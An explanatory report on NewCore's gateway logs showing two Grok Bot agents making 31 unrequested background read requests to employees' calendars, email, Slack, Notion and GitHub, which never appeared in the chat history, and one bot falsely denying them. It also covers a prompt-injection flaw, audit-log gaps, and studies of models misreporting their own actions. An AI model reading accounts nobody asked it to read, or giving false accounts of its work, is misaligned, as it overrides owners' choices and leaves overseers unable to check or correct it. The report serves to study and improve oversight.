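# How NewCore's gateway logs revealed Grok Bot's background data requests

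## Grok Bot, connected accounts and the gateway between them

In November 2026 NewCore, a company that sells identity-security software, reported that two AI agents connected to its employees' accounts had tried to read work data that nobody had asked them to read. The agents were Grok Bots, a product of the AI company xAI, and NewCore counted 31 such requests. NewCore's gateway, software that sits between the agents and the accounts, recorded and held all of them, so no request reached any data, according to the company. None of the 31 requests appeared in the chat history or logs that Grok Bot shows its users.

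According to Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026), the matter was raised by Ido Hoorvitch, a researcher at NewCore. The article's headline said that Grok Bot takes unapproved actions "by design". Whether that is fair depends on what leads an agent to act when nobody has written to it, and on whose permission it uses. xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, also appears on its own pages as SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI.

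### Agents and turns

A chatbot replies to messages with text, so its bad advice has no effect unless a person acts on it. An agent is a language model with tools attached, so it can also take actions, such as searching a mailbox, adding a calendar entry or running a command on a computer. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* includes Grok Bot among the systems that "plan, use tools, and take actions", whereas older systems only answered.

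Agents work in turns. At the start of a turn, the software around the model assembles a context, typically the bot's standing instructions, its saved notes, the recent conversation and whatever has just happened. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a short structured instruction that names a tool and its inputs, such as a mail search for anything that arrived since yesterday. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model makes no further calls. A single turn may therefore contain a dozen requests to outside accounts or none, and it does not have to end with a message to anyone.

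The model does nothing between turns. An agent is "always-on" if something keeps starting its turns, so it makes sense to ask what started the turn in which any given action happened.

A turn usually starts with a message from the owner, the person on whose account the bot runs. These messages take priority over background work and can redirect a turn already under way, according to *Work with Grok Bot*, a guide from Cursor, the coding-tool company whose accounts Grok Bot uses for sign-in. Routines also start turns. A routine is a recurring task that the owner has set up for one bot. According to xAI's *Skills and routines*, it can run on a schedule or when an event comes in, such as an email, a Slack message, a GitHub event or a webhook call (a signal that one web service sends to another). In both cases, the bot is acting on an instruction that a person wrote, even if they wrote it weeks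 ago and have since forgotten it.

xAI's servers can also start a turn without a message from the owner, and the model's output determines whether anything follows. "Background check" is a convenient name for such a turn, and is close to a phrase that xAI's support staff later used. The owner has not given an instruction for the particular piece of work, although xAI did tell users at launch that bots would become more proactive over time.

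Grok Bot already treats work differently when the owner is absent. If a bot needs approval in a chat where the owner is taking part, the request waits. If a routine or another bot's message started the work, the request lapses after about 30 minutes, according to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*.

### Grok Bot

xAI released Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026, at first to subscribers on three of its more expensive plans. xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents the bots as teammates and gives examples from inside the company. A sales bot updates customer records from call notes, an operations bot processes invoices that arrive in Gmail, and an engineering bot reproduces a fault, files a ticket and hands the repair to a second bot. Ten days later xAI opened the product to several cheaper plans and offered everyone else a limited trial, as Copes recounts in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*.

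InfoQ (2026) contrasts Grok Bot with Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which mainly write software and run terminal commands. A coding agent can do most of its job inside one code repository, but Grok Bot needs wide access to personal work data, including its owner's inbox and calendar, to chase invoices and prepare meetings.

All of a user's bots run on one cloud computer and share its files, browser sessions and logins. Each bot has its own screen and can work in parallel with the others. Bots keep separate conversations and learned roles, but shared files and direct handoffs can carry context from one to another. xAI therefore warns in the same FAQ: "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." An owner who gives the inbox to one bot and the company wiki to another divides the work between them but does not separate their access.

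The owner talks to the bots through an app on a phone or desktop computer, and the same conversations appear on every signed-in device. Closing the app or the laptop does not stop a background turn or a routine. When a bot searches a Gmail account, the request normally travels from xAI's cloud to Google's without passing through the owner's laptop, so the monitoring software that many companies install on staff machines would miss it. A bot can work through the owner's desktop if the owner allows it to run commands there or switches on the option to route its web traffic through that computer.

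The owner does see the transcript, which Cursor says includes tool activity, computer use and approval requests as well as ordinary messages. Some actions also need the owner's approval, depending on the tool, the risk and Auto Review, a built-in automated check that either lets an action run or asks the owner first. xAI advises owners to add "Ask first" rules for sending, publishing, deleting, purchasing and changing production systems. These actions all change something. The list does not include reading data, which is what the requests reported by NewCore were for.

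Grok Bot picks a model for each task. The model may come from xAI or another provider, and the choice can change between requests. The product does not display which model it used, so an odd request from Grok Bot did not necessarily come from a Grok model. This also limits what anyone can conclude about the cause.

### Connecting an account

A bot can reach an email, calendar, Slack, Notion or GitHub account only after the owner has connected the account. The instructions from Railway, a company that hosts software for developers, are typical. The owner finds Railway in Grok Bot's plugin directory, adds it, and signs in to Railway from the plugin's page.

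The sign-in uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service the use of an account at another without handing over the password. It generally works like this:

1. The agent's platform sends the owner to the account provider's own login page.
2. The owner signs in there and approves a list of permissions, for example to read mail and calendar entries.
3. The provider issues a token, a long string of characters that works as a key for those permissions and no others.
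4. The platform stores the token and attaches it to every later call.

Tokens often expire within hours, but the platform usually also holds a longer-lived token that it can exchange for a new one without asking the owner again. The permission then lasts until somebody revokes it or the provider ends it. In its connector documentation for the separate Grok chat app, xAI writes, "you connect once and Grok can access your data on demand."

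A connected account gives the bot delegated permission to act with the owner's rights, and its calls carry the owner's identity. X's developer documentation describes this arrangement for X's own tools. An agent uses them with the permissions of the user's X account, and connecting software adds a fresh token to every call. A mail provider that receives such a call checks the token and finds it valid. The provider may well be able to tell which application is calling, but it cannot tell from the token whether the owner asked for the search a minute ago, set up a routine for it in October, or doesn't know it is happening.

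The owner consents once, to the connection, and any number of requests can follow. A request that nobody asked for can still be technically authorised, in which case it will pass an ordinary permission check. eWeek similarly warned IT departments that an agent that can sign in to business systems may inherit access to customer records, email and internal applications.

Calls also don't automatically carry the right identity. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes how engineers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, discovered this when they began connecting agents to internal tools. In one test, a service rejected a call because it appeared to come from a machine account instead of the engineer who had made the request. In another, an agent proposed a code change for an engineer, and GitHub listed the agent's app as the author. Snap decided that when an agent acts for a person, its call must pass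 access checks as both the person and the agent. Under plain delegation, the agent just uses the person's permissions.

### MCP and the place of the gateway

The Snap tools use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which X's advertising documentation defines as "the open standard for connecting LLM agents to tools". The standard means that agent makers don't have to write separate code for each service. A service runs an MCP server that publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The agent's software shows this list to the model. When the model calls a tool, the server carries out the call on the account and returns the result. X's advertising server offers 23 tools.

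An agent needs little more than an address to use such a server. *Connect to Grok Bot*, a help page from the software company Quentn, tells customers to type a short command with the server's address into a chat with the bot. Grok Bot asks for confirmation and shows the tools it has found, and the customer then authorises the connection.

The address can also be that of a gateway. A gateway appears to the bot as one more MCP server with tools for mail, calendar and so on, while the servers that actually reach the accounts sit behind it. xAI lists "an internal MCP gateway" among the things customers can connect to the Grok chat app. With a gateway in place, a request goes from the bot on its cloud computer to the gateway, then to the server for the particular account, and then to the account itself. Results come back the same way.

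A gateway can log each call as it arrives and then pass it on, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. While the gateway holds a call, the account does not receive it and no data comes back. The 31 events are best described as "requests" because a log of held calls is evidence that a bot tried to read something and did not succeed by that route.

Companies had begun to build and publish gateways well before NewCore's report. Snap's gateway handles calls to more than 60 MCP servers with over 1,100 tools. In the week ending 11 October 2026, it carried about 1.6 million calls from employees and their in-house agent, plus several million from automated workloads. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira that checks every MCP call against a profile. It also keeps account credentials out of the agent's configuration, where an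 intruder could read them.

A customer's gateway log helps establish what the Grok Bots did because the gateway keeps it outside xAI's systems, and neither the bot nor xAI writes it. The log covers only calls that pass through the gateway, and a bot bypasses the gateway when it signs in to a website through the browser on its cloud computer.

### NewCore

NewCore came out of stealth on 15 June 2026 with $66 million in funding at a valuation of $300 million. Dina (2026) reports in *NewCore raises $66m to give AI agents an identity* that the money came from a $16 million pre-seed round led by Index Ventures and Cyberstarts and a larger seed round led by Evolution Equity Partners. The chief executive, Zohar Alon, previously founded Dome9, a cloud-security firm that Check Point bought in 2018. His co-founders are Amihai Neiderman, the chief technology officer, and Erez Yarkoni, the chief revenue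 officer. Neiderman once led research in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, and Yarkoni was chief information officer of T-Mobile US and Telstra. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NewCore launches security-first identities for AI agents* that the company had more than 50 employees in Tel Aviv and San Francisco at launch.

NewCore sells a platform that manages the identities of a company's staff and AI agents together, and competes with Microsoft and Okta. The platform gives each agent its own identity, sets what it can access and logs what it does. According to Wheatley, Alon argues that existing login systems date from a time when every user was human, and that agents need narrow permissions that a company can withdraw at any moment. Dina describes the current situation as a mess in which agents "borrow human logins or run on static keys nobody tracks". A Grok Bot with delegated permission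 to its owner's mailbox is a fair example of an agent borrowing a human login.

NewCore had a commercial interest in what it found, because it sells the kind of control that the episode advertises. The accounts also belonged to its own employees, and the log came from its own gateway. These are good reasons to separate the log entries from the company's interpretation of them, though they don't make the entries false.

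## What the gateway recorded over five days

The two Grok Bots at NewCore made 31 requests over five days. They tried to read from calendars, email, Slack, Notion and GitHub, but neither tried to send, edit or delete anything.

This was closer to a medical case report, a careful description of one or two patients, than to a controlled experiment. Such a report can show that something happens but gives little evidence of how often.

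NewCore reported the behaviour to Grok Bot support on 4 November, according to Ubergizmo, so it had seen at least some of it by then. xAI had released version 1.0 two days earlier. The announcement, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), advertised bots that "take on work without being asked". If the requests began before 2 November, the new version cannot have caused them unless xAI had switched on parts of it earlier.

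The product was also changing quickly. *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, cites another security company, Profero, which counted more than 240 version updates in a little over 75 days, or about three a day. At that pace, five days of observation would span some 16 versions, and anyone who repeats the exercise today is testing different software.

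### One request, step by step

Suppose that the request is a search of the owner's calendar for tomorrow's meetings. It would go as follows:

1. A turn begins on the bot's cloud computer, without a message from the owner. The model produces a tool call that names the calendar search and the dates.
2. The call goes to NewCore's gateway, which the bot uses as its route to the calendar. The gateway logs the call and holds it.
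3. The gateway alerts the owner and waits for approval.
4. Three minutes pass and nobody approves. The request expires.
5. The gateway never forwards the call, so the calendar service does not receive it and the bot gets no data back.

The log shows that nobody approved the 31 requests within three minutes, but not whether anyone wanted them. A request can expire without being refused, since even a useful one expires if the owner is asleep when the alert arrives. NewCore knows from its employees that nobody wanted these 31.

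Three minutes is also short. Grok Bot's own approval requests last about ten times as long when a routine has started the work. An owner in a meeting or making lunch could easily miss the gateway's alert.

Without the gateway, the reads would probably have gone through. Ubergizmo notes that the bot asks for permission before it writes data or changes something in an app, and none of the 31 requests would have done either. The owner had already connected the accounts, so the providers had no obvious reason to reject the calls. NewCore's employees had a second chance to refuse only because the company had placed its own product between the bot and the accounts.

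### What the number counts

The gateway recorded thirty-one requests from two bots in five days, or about three per bot per day. This average is a poor guide to what either bot was doing, because one turn can produce several requests. A bot that looks once at each of five apps makes five requests in one turn, so seven such turns would more than account for the total.

Retries could also have raised the count. When a tool call fails, the software normally returns an error to the model, which often tries again. If the bots repeated each read once, the 31 entries would represent only 15 or 16 separate lookups. If they repeated each read twice, the entries would represent about ten. Retries tend to appear in a log as the same bot calling the same tool with the same inputs shortly after the previous attempt timed out, so a reader with the individual entries could group them and count again.

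The hold could also have lowered the number of requests, because reading email usually takes more than one call. A bot searches the mailbox, gets a list of messages, opens two or three that look relevant and perhaps follows a link to a Notion page. If the first search expires, the bot has no list to work from and never makes the later calls. Without the hold, a bot might have made many more requests from the same starting point.

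These two effects change the total in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the total which was larger. All 31 calls were blocked, so the count is not a sound estimate of how much a Grok Bot reads when its calls are allowed.

### The second bot

The second bot's history is the more interesting part of NewCore's account, because its owner had told it several times that they did not want more help.

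The owner had first used the bot for real work. The bot then offered to take on a recurring task, and the owner declined. This happened four times. The bot wrote that it would stop offering. About 15 hours later, it sent requests to every app it had ever been connected to.

The offers were normal behaviour for the product. According to SpaceXSI, bots can volunteer for jobs they notice need doing, follow up on unfinished tasks and anticipate what a team will need next. Repeated offers may be annoying, but the owner can see them and say no. The later requests did not appear in the bot's chat history, and the owner had no chance to refuse them. The owner learned of them from the gateway.

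The 15-hour gap makes it unlikely that the requests were the tail end of the earlier conversation, so something probably started a new turn. A bot finishing a particular job would be expected to start with the one or two apps that the job involved. The requests covered all the apps, which looks more like a general search for something to do, though this is an inference from the pattern.

In the sequence above, the owner turned down four offers to take on recurring tasks. The owner did not tell the bot to stop looking at the apps, and might not have known that it would look at them. Ubergizmo nevertheless wrote that Grok Bot "ignores user commands to stop", and the headline of a French article on the developer site Developpez.com, *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés*, also says that the bots ignored orders to stop.

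The bot's promise was equally narrow. It said it would stop offering, and a request to read a calendar is not an offer. Unless the bot made a fifth offer, it literally kept its word. Most people who had said no four times would still feel that the bot had misunderstood what they were refusing.

Ubergizmo also claims that users cannot stop the automatic check-ins through chat prompts. This may well be true, since xAI's servers start the checks and a chat message does not necessarily change what those servers do. But the second bot's history doesn't test the claim. To test it, an owner would have to write something like "do not check my apps unless I ask", and a log would have to show whether the requests continued. This owner was obviously unwilling, but the four refusals were of something else, so they are weaker evidence.

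The sequence also doesn't show that the refusals caused the requests. The bot may have looked for other work because it had no recurring task, or xAI's servers might have started the same check at the same hour even if the owner had accepted all four offers. NewCore can't tell which explanation is right from one bot with one history. It could have learned more by giving several bots the same connections and the same work, then accepting all offers from half of them and declining all offers from the rest.

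### Night hours and closed laptops

NewCore also pointed out that some of the requests came at night or while the owner's laptop was closed, suggesting that the owner could not have been asking for anything at the time.

Because the bots run in the cloud, it is normal for one to send a request after its owner has closed their laptop and gone to bed. If the laptop was asleep, the bot cannot have been working through that machine.

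The lid is better evidence of what the owner is doing, but a closed lid doesn't rule out that they are using Grok Bot. They are probably not typing on the laptop, although some people use a closed laptop with an external screen and keyboard. They could also be messaging the bot from a phone. SpaceXAI says Grok Bot has had an iOS app since the first day of the beta. A message from the app can start a turn, just as one from the desktop can. Late at night, an owner who asks about tomorrow's calendar is arguably most likely to do so from a phone in bed.

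The chat history can help rule out a message sent from a phone, because a message typed on a phone at two in the morning should appear on the laptop at nine. If the history has no message from that time and the owner says they wrote nothing, the phone explanation becomes hard to maintain. The absence of a message is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the same history failed to show the 31 requests. However, a history that omits background tool calls could still be a complete record of what people typed, and the employee's own recollection does not depend on it.

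Even if the owner was asleep when the bot made a request, the owner may have given the instruction earlier. A routine can run on a schedule at night, or start when an email arrives from a colleague in another time zone. A list of the bot's routines on the right days could distinguish a forgotten routine from a background check, but the time of a request can't. The four refusals in the second bot's case help a little, because they show that the owner had not agreed to those four recurring tasks, but the owner may have set up others.

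A colleague could also have started the work by messaging one of NewCore's bots while the owner slept, but only if that bot was shared rather than private. SpaceXSI describes Team Bots, which several people can share and use from Slack or Microsoft Teams. Or another bot on the same account could have handed over the work, and the owner might not have noticed.

The most worrying possibility is that an intruder made the requests that no employee had made. Omri Segev Moyal of Profero found that a single malicious command, inserted into what a Grok Bot reads, could break out of the bot's isolated workspace and take full control of the server, as קאהאן reports. From there, an attacker could take over connected services such as email and calendar. Profero says that it told xAI on 24 August and that the vulnerability was still open more than 75 days later, after NewCore had made its own report to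 support. An intrusion was therefore possible in principle, but there is no sign that one happened at NewCore, and xAI's support staff later described background checks that would fit the requests without an intruder. Even so, a security team that sees an agent try to access the mailbox at night would be right to consider a break-in first.

The night hours and closed lids are best treated as supporting evidence. They make it less likely that an owner was at work making requests, but they do little to distinguish background checks from routines or other people's requests. The stronger evidence is the combination of employees who say they asked for nothing, conversations without a matching message, and xAI's later explanation.

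### Requested, not accessed

The Grok bots ran on cloud computers, and by NewCore's account the gateway held all 31 requests, so none returned any data. The French headline on Developpez.com wrongly says that bots installed on employees' computers "accessed" data in calendars, email, Slack and GitHub accounts. The summary beneath it more accurately describes 31 requests directed at the apps.

קאהאן chose the better verb in the introduction to the ynet article, which says that agents "tried" to get to email and calendars even after users had refused. But in the second bot's history, users had refused offers of recurring work, and the owners had connected their email and calendar accounts themselves. Readers will naturally take the introduction's wording to mean that users had refused access to those accounts.

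Ubergizmo's statement that Grok Bot "executes unapproved actions" is partly accurate. Sending a request is an action of a sort, and no owner had approved these requests. But the bots completed none of the 31 reads and did not attempt the kind of action most readers will imagine, such as sending an email or changing a file.

"No data" also applies only to these 31 requests. The second bot had worked for its owner before this began and had presumably read whatever that work required, so its conversations and files may well have contained company information throughout the five days. The gateway prevented further reading by this route but could not remove information the bot already had.

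Because the requests failed, NewCore had a near miss rather than a possible data incident. Their failure matters less for judging the design of Grok Bot, because the bots had no information that the requests would fail when they sent them, and a company without a gateway would have had nothing to hold them.

### Two bots at one company

Two bots are enough to show that the behaviour exists, but far too few to show how common it is. Even if NewCore had picked two Grok Bots at random from all those in use and both had made unrequested reads, the share of bots behaving this way could, by the usual statistical standard, be anywhere from roughly a fifth to all of them. If the share were only 22 per cent, both bots in a random pair would still make such reads about one time in 20.

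The real sample is weaker because the two bots belonged to employees of the same company, who may have connected similar apps and chosen similar settings. The number of other Grok Bots at NewCore matters too. If these were the only two, the requests would suggest a standard feature of the product, but if 38 others made no such requests, these two accounts would seem unusual.

There was also no comparison group. Logs from other always-on agents behind the same gateway would have shown whether Grok Bot was unusual. Logs from a Grok Bot whose owner had connected the same accounts but never given it any work would have shown whether the checks depend on earlier tasks. Without these comparisons, the log shows what these two bots did, but not which feature of the bots or their owners accounted for their behavior.

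The choice of observation period also affects the result. Thirty-one requests seem frequent over five days, but over 30 days they would average about one every two days for each bot. If an investigator starts counting at the first strange request and stops when there is enough for a report, the rate will be higher than over a period fixed in advance.

NewCore's commercial interest as a seller of such controls deserves the most attention here, because the company decided which bots to describe, which days to count and whether to count a retry as a separate request. Those choices could make the total larger or the story neater even if NewCore made them honestly.

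NewCore is much less likely to have invented the requests outright. xAI runs the computers that sent them and should be able to check the time and target of each one against its own records. A security company that made up 31 events on another company's servers would risk a lot for little gain, particularly when a handful of real ones would have made the same point. The existence of the requests is therefore the best-supported part of NewCore's account. The total of 31 depends more on how the company counted, and any claim about Grok Bots in general would need evidence from bots that belong to somebody else.

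## What Grok Bot's own records and answers showed

NewCore looked for the 31 requests in the chat with each bot, in the stored chat history and in the logs that Grok Bot shows its users, and found none. The owner of the second bot also asked it about the requests. It checked and answered that it had made none.

Without a gateway, an owner would have had only these records and the bot's answer. Because the two agreed, most people would have stopped looking.

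### The missing entries

The chat normally shows a bot's tool activity, such as a calendar search. Neither the chats at NewCore nor the stored history had such entries for the 31 requests.

More was missing than the 31 tool calls. According to Ubergizmo, a background check itself leaves no record in the chat or its history. Even without a list of calls, a one-line record of the bot's 2 a.m. check would have given the owner something to ask about.

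Other kinds of unattended work leave records the owner can see. In the phone app, a bot's profile lists its routines with a run history, and when one bot hands a job to another, the handoff appears in the conversation, as Cursor explains. An owner who relies on these records has no obvious reason to suspect that they omit background checks.

Leaving the checks out of the chat may have been deliberate. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) says that agents which outlast a single session made the designers reconsider "when its work should become visible". A bot that wakes several times a day and usually finds nothing to do would soon fill a chat with useless notices. That is a fair reason to keep the checks out of the chat but a poor one to keep them out of the logs, because people open a log to find what the chat leaves out.

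NewCore's gateway may also have contributed to the gap, because all 31 calls expired without a result. If Grok Bot adds a call to the history only when a result comes back, the history would omit these calls but include successful ones. Ubergizmo's more general statement is only weak evidence against this, because Ubergizmo relies on NewCore, whose calls all failed. Connecting a bot to a calendar of invented meetings and letting a background read succeed would show whether successful calls appear in the history.

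### Turns that began on xAI's servers

NewCore traced the requests to turns that the platform's servers had started. Grok Bot's design allows this. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security* explains that the desktop or phone app sends a message to Cursor's servers, which then call a model, operate the bot's cloud computer and send calls to connected apps. Only the first step involves the owner's device, so if the servers start a turn themselves, the remaining steps can run as usual with the same permissions.

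Calls to remote MCP servers also leave from Cursor's servers, not from the bot's cloud computer. Their origin doesn't show whether they were background checks, because calls the owner asked for take the same path.

NewCore's conclusion therefore depends partly on ruling out other explanations, and the evidence for it is good but indirect. xAI presumably records what started each turn, and those records would show directly whether any of the 31 requests came from a forgotten routine or another bot.

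### The enterprise audit log

A large company might expect its administrators to have a better record than its employees do. xAI opened Grok Bot to enterprise customers on 3 September 2026, two months before NewCore contacted support. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) announced "access, network, and audit controls" but gave no details of what they would log. Cursor published those details separately. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks software changes, lists a Grok Bot security page added on 3 September that covers several subjects, including logging.

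The security page describes an audit log for what it calls control-plane events, meaning changes to how the system is set up. These include bot creation, changes to members' access, Slack account links, routines and MCP authentication. If an employee connected a Gmail account on Monday and the bot searched it 40 times by Friday, the log as described would contain the sign-in but none of the searches.

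Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* lists what the audit log leaves out, including prompts, agents' responses and "Grok Bot actions such as shell commands and browser navigation". The log has an event type for routines, but a background check is not a routine. So the audit log would not have recorded the requests that NewCore found, even for an enterprise customer.

Bot actions are recorded separately, through a feature called Action Recording. xAI offers it only to enterprise customers and leaves it off by default. Once a company turns it on, Cursor keeps the recorded actions in an internal store for 90 days. They don't appear on the audit log page, so the company has to set up an export through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending such records to a monitoring system, to receive them. An older privacy setting disables the recording. A company that first heard of background checks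 in November could not turn on the recording to recover what its bots had done in October.

It is unclear whether Action Recording would have captured the 31 requests, because SpaceXAI's description of logging does not mention background checks. There is a reasonable chance that it would have, since a calendar search is a bot action in the ordinary sense. But Cursor's examples are shell commands and browser navigation, which happen on the cloud computer, whereas calls to remote MCP servers leave from Cursor's servers. A customer could find out by running the recording and a gateway together for a week and checking whether each call at the gateway has a matching event.

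Even a matching event could mislead an administrator. SpaceXAI presents it as an advantage that "every action stays attributable to a named member", but a background check uses the owner's permissions. If the record had only a name, a time and an action, it would look as if an employee had read their own calendar at three in the morning. The administrator would also need to know what had started the turn.

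Some enterprise customers install their own monitoring software on the bots' cloud computers, which xAI allows. This could help catch a suspicious shell command, but it would probably miss a background search of Gmail through a connected app, because the call starts outside those computers.

The most promising of xAI's controls is inference hooks, a beta feature that the company doesn't present as a log. Cursor sends each model request to a security server chosen by the customer, which allows or refuses the request before the model runs. A background check has to run a model before it can search a mailbox, so if "each" includes requests that xAI's servers start, the customer would see the check begin. The hook does not inspect the tool call itself, but when a turn continues after a call, the software sends the result back to the model in another request, which also passes through the hook.

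Customers on the cheaper self-serve team plan have a usage page, but they don't get the audit log or Action Recording and can't use inference hooks. SpaceXAI's *Teams and enterprises* mentions the usage page first in its answer to the question "Can I see what Bots did on behalf of my team?" Background checks use computing power, so if xAI counts them, a rise in usage on a quiet night might hint at them. It would not show which apps a bot had tried to read.

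### The second bot's denial

The second bot was the one that sent requests to all its connected apps after its owner had turned down four offers of help. If the gateway's log is right, the bot's denial was false, but NewCore did not interpret the denial as concealment.

Ubergizmo, by contrast, writes that the agent ignores commands to stop and "subsequently denies taking those actions". It reports the denial accurately, but placing it after an account of disobedience makes it sound like a cover-up.

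For important work, Cursor advises owners to ask a bot for "a concise action log" and a clear division between completed actions and those that still need approval. This is sensible advice for a job that the bot can look back on. Judging by the second bot's answer, though, an action log for the night in question would have been empty.

### How a model can deny its own calls

A language model keeps no memory from one turn to the next. It can report on earlier work only from text that the surrounding software puts in its context or that it looks up in records during the turn.

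Suppose a background turn runs at 2 a.m. and the model tries to search Notion. During that turn, the context contains the call and the error returned when it expires. When the turn ends, the software either stores this text or discards it. At 9 a.m. the owner asks about the call, and the software builds a new context. If this contains nothing from the 2 a.m. turn, the model has little more than the chat history to go on. It finds no call to Notion there and writes that there wasn't one.

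It may not even be the same model, since Grok Bot can choose a different one for each request.

The bot also carries visible work into later turns in a shortened form. Cursor says that a bot keeps preferences, important facts and summaries of its work so that it does not have to replay every earlier message. A summary might mention that the bot prepared for a client meeting but leave out the six searches it ran. A turn in which every call expired would leave very little to summarise.

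The second bot checked before it answered, but it could easily have missed the calls. They did not appear in the conversation, and the apps had no record of them because the gateway had held them before they arrived. NewCore's gateway log was the only place certain to contain them, and a bot that reaches its tools through a gateway may not have permission to read that gateway's log.

Grok Bot mistakenly treated an empty search as proof that nothing had happened. If it had said only that it could find no record of the calls, that would have been true, and the owner would have known to look elsewhere. xAI could make such a reply more likely by stating in the bots' standing instructions that background turns exist and that the chat history omits them. Saving those turns where the bot can find them would be even better.

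### Deception, a missing record or a poor check

There are three plausible explanations for the denial. The bot may have had the calls in its context and lied about them. It may have answered in line with records that omitted them. Or it may have claimed a check that it never properly made. They would leave different evidence behind:

| Explanation | Context when the bot answered | What the bot did before answering | Effect of a second, thorough search |
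|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Contained the calls or a note of them | Any amount of checking, or none | The bot has the evidence but may still deny the calls |
| Missing record | Contained nothing about the calls | Searched the records it could reach | Still finds nothing |
| Poor check | Did not show the calls, although a stored record did | Searched too little, or not at all | Finds the calls |

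The full text that the model received with the owner's question would be the most useful evidence. If that text did not include the calls and the bot did not find them while checking, the bot cannot have been hiding them. xAI may have kept this text, and an enterprise customer with an inference hook could keep its own copy.

The transcript should also include any search the bot made through old conversations or files while answering, because the owner started that turn with a message. If the bot wrote that it had checked but the transcript contains no search, it can at most have reviewed the text already in its context, which many people would not call checking.

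The record may have been missing and the bot's check may also have been poor. The bot may have read only the last few messages, claimed to have looked through everything, and happened to reach the same answer that a thorough search would have given. In that case xAI needs to fix both faults, because a bot that doesn't search the stored history will keep denying background turns even if xAI adds them to it.

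Confronting the bot with the gateway's entries would be a weak test. Language models tend to give way when a user insists, so an apology would not prove that the bot had found anything. A better test would mix real entries with invented ones. A bot with access to the record should admit only the real calls, so admitting the invented ones too would show that it was just agreeing with its owner.

As a control, NewCore could also have had an owner ask the bot to search the calendar, wait 15 hours, and then ask whether it had searched the calendar recently. If the bot answers correctly about visible turns but wrongly about background ones, the missing record probably caused the errors. If it gets both wrong, its self-reports are unreliable in general.

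On the present evidence, Grok Bot most likely failed to find the calls because it had no record of them. The owner could not find them in the chat history either, and the bot draws on the same history. An app can hide text from its user and still pass it to the model, so the bot may have seen more than the owner did. But it could have been deceptive only if the calls were in its context, and nothing in NewCore's account suggests that they were. By contrast, ABC News reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI agent took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied having done so.

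### How accurately models report their own work

Other AI systems have made false reports of this kind. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 in conversations where it had no tool for running code. It often claimed to have run code anyway. For example, when a tester asked for a random prime number, it described a program it claimed to have used to find one. The number was not prime, and the model blamed a copying error.

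This is the reverse of what happened at NewCore, since o3 claimed actions it had not taken. Yet one of the causes the Transluce researchers propose is very similar. OpenAI's software removes a model's private reasoning from the context after each turn. If a user then asks how the model reached an answer, the model no longer has access to that reasoning and may invent a plausible account. This is one of several hypotheses the researchers offer, another being that training rewards convincing answers.

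OpenAI measured a simpler version of the problem when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts. A reliable model should reply that there is no image. The older o3 gave confident answers about the absent charts 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. The test concerns what a model has seen rather than what it has done, but the model, much like the second bot, can either point out that something is missing or answer as if nothing were. The large difference between the two models suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce such false answers.

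The chart test was designed to catch the model out, so its percentages are much higher than users would normally see. In a large sample of conversations chosen to represent ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI classed 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of those from GPT-5 with reasoning as "deceptive", a term it uses broadly.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, from December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" after its answer, listing the instructions it was under and stating whether it had followed them. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not reduce the model's reward for its main answer. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

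That result is encouraging for agents that report on work they can still see. The model wrote each confession right after its answer, with the whole task in its context. The second bot, by contrast, had to answer a question about earlier turns that were missing from its history. Training for honesty might have led it to admit that its records could be incomplete, but could not have restored the missing calls to its history.

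Newer models can be less forthcoming than older ones. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, OpenAI found that they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

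Requests from the Grok Bots at NewCore expired without approval 31 times, and the chats contain no mention of these expirations. An instruction to report blocked calls, like the ones OpenAI added to Codex, might have alerted the bots' owners to the background checks on the first night, but only if a background turn can post a message to the chat.

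## What xAI had told users, and how it responded

By early September, xAI had said in its launch post and design notes that Grok Bot could begin work without a message and could use the accounts its owner had connected. Owners would have had to infer that the bot might combine these abilities and go through their accounts at night, looking for something to do. Much of the argument over NewCore's findings is about whether disclosing the two abilities amounted to disclosing this behavior.

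### From the launch post to version 1.0

At launch on 11 August, SpaceXAI wrote that bots would become more proactive with time, "picking up work before you need to ask". In the same post, it described bots signing in to people's existing tools and working across their inboxes, and gave the example of a bot following up on a thread its owner had dropped. A bot has to look at a thread to know it has gone quiet, so a careful reader could have guessed that bots would do some reading unasked, though a bot could also notice the dropped thread while doing an assigned job.

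xAI published a full set of documentation the same day. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) lists the new pages, including one on approvals and one on settings. Owners therefore had advice on limiting a bot from the start, although neither page, as it stood in late October, described checks that xAI's own servers could start.

The design post of 3 September was more direct about work without a prompt. SpaceXAI said that a schedule, an event or another bot could also start a session, but it did not list its own servers. It added that "more work may begin without the user being present at all", but this came at the end of a passage about routines, which the user defines beforehand. An owner who took the list as complete would have responded to an odd request at 2 a.m. by looking for a forgotten routine.

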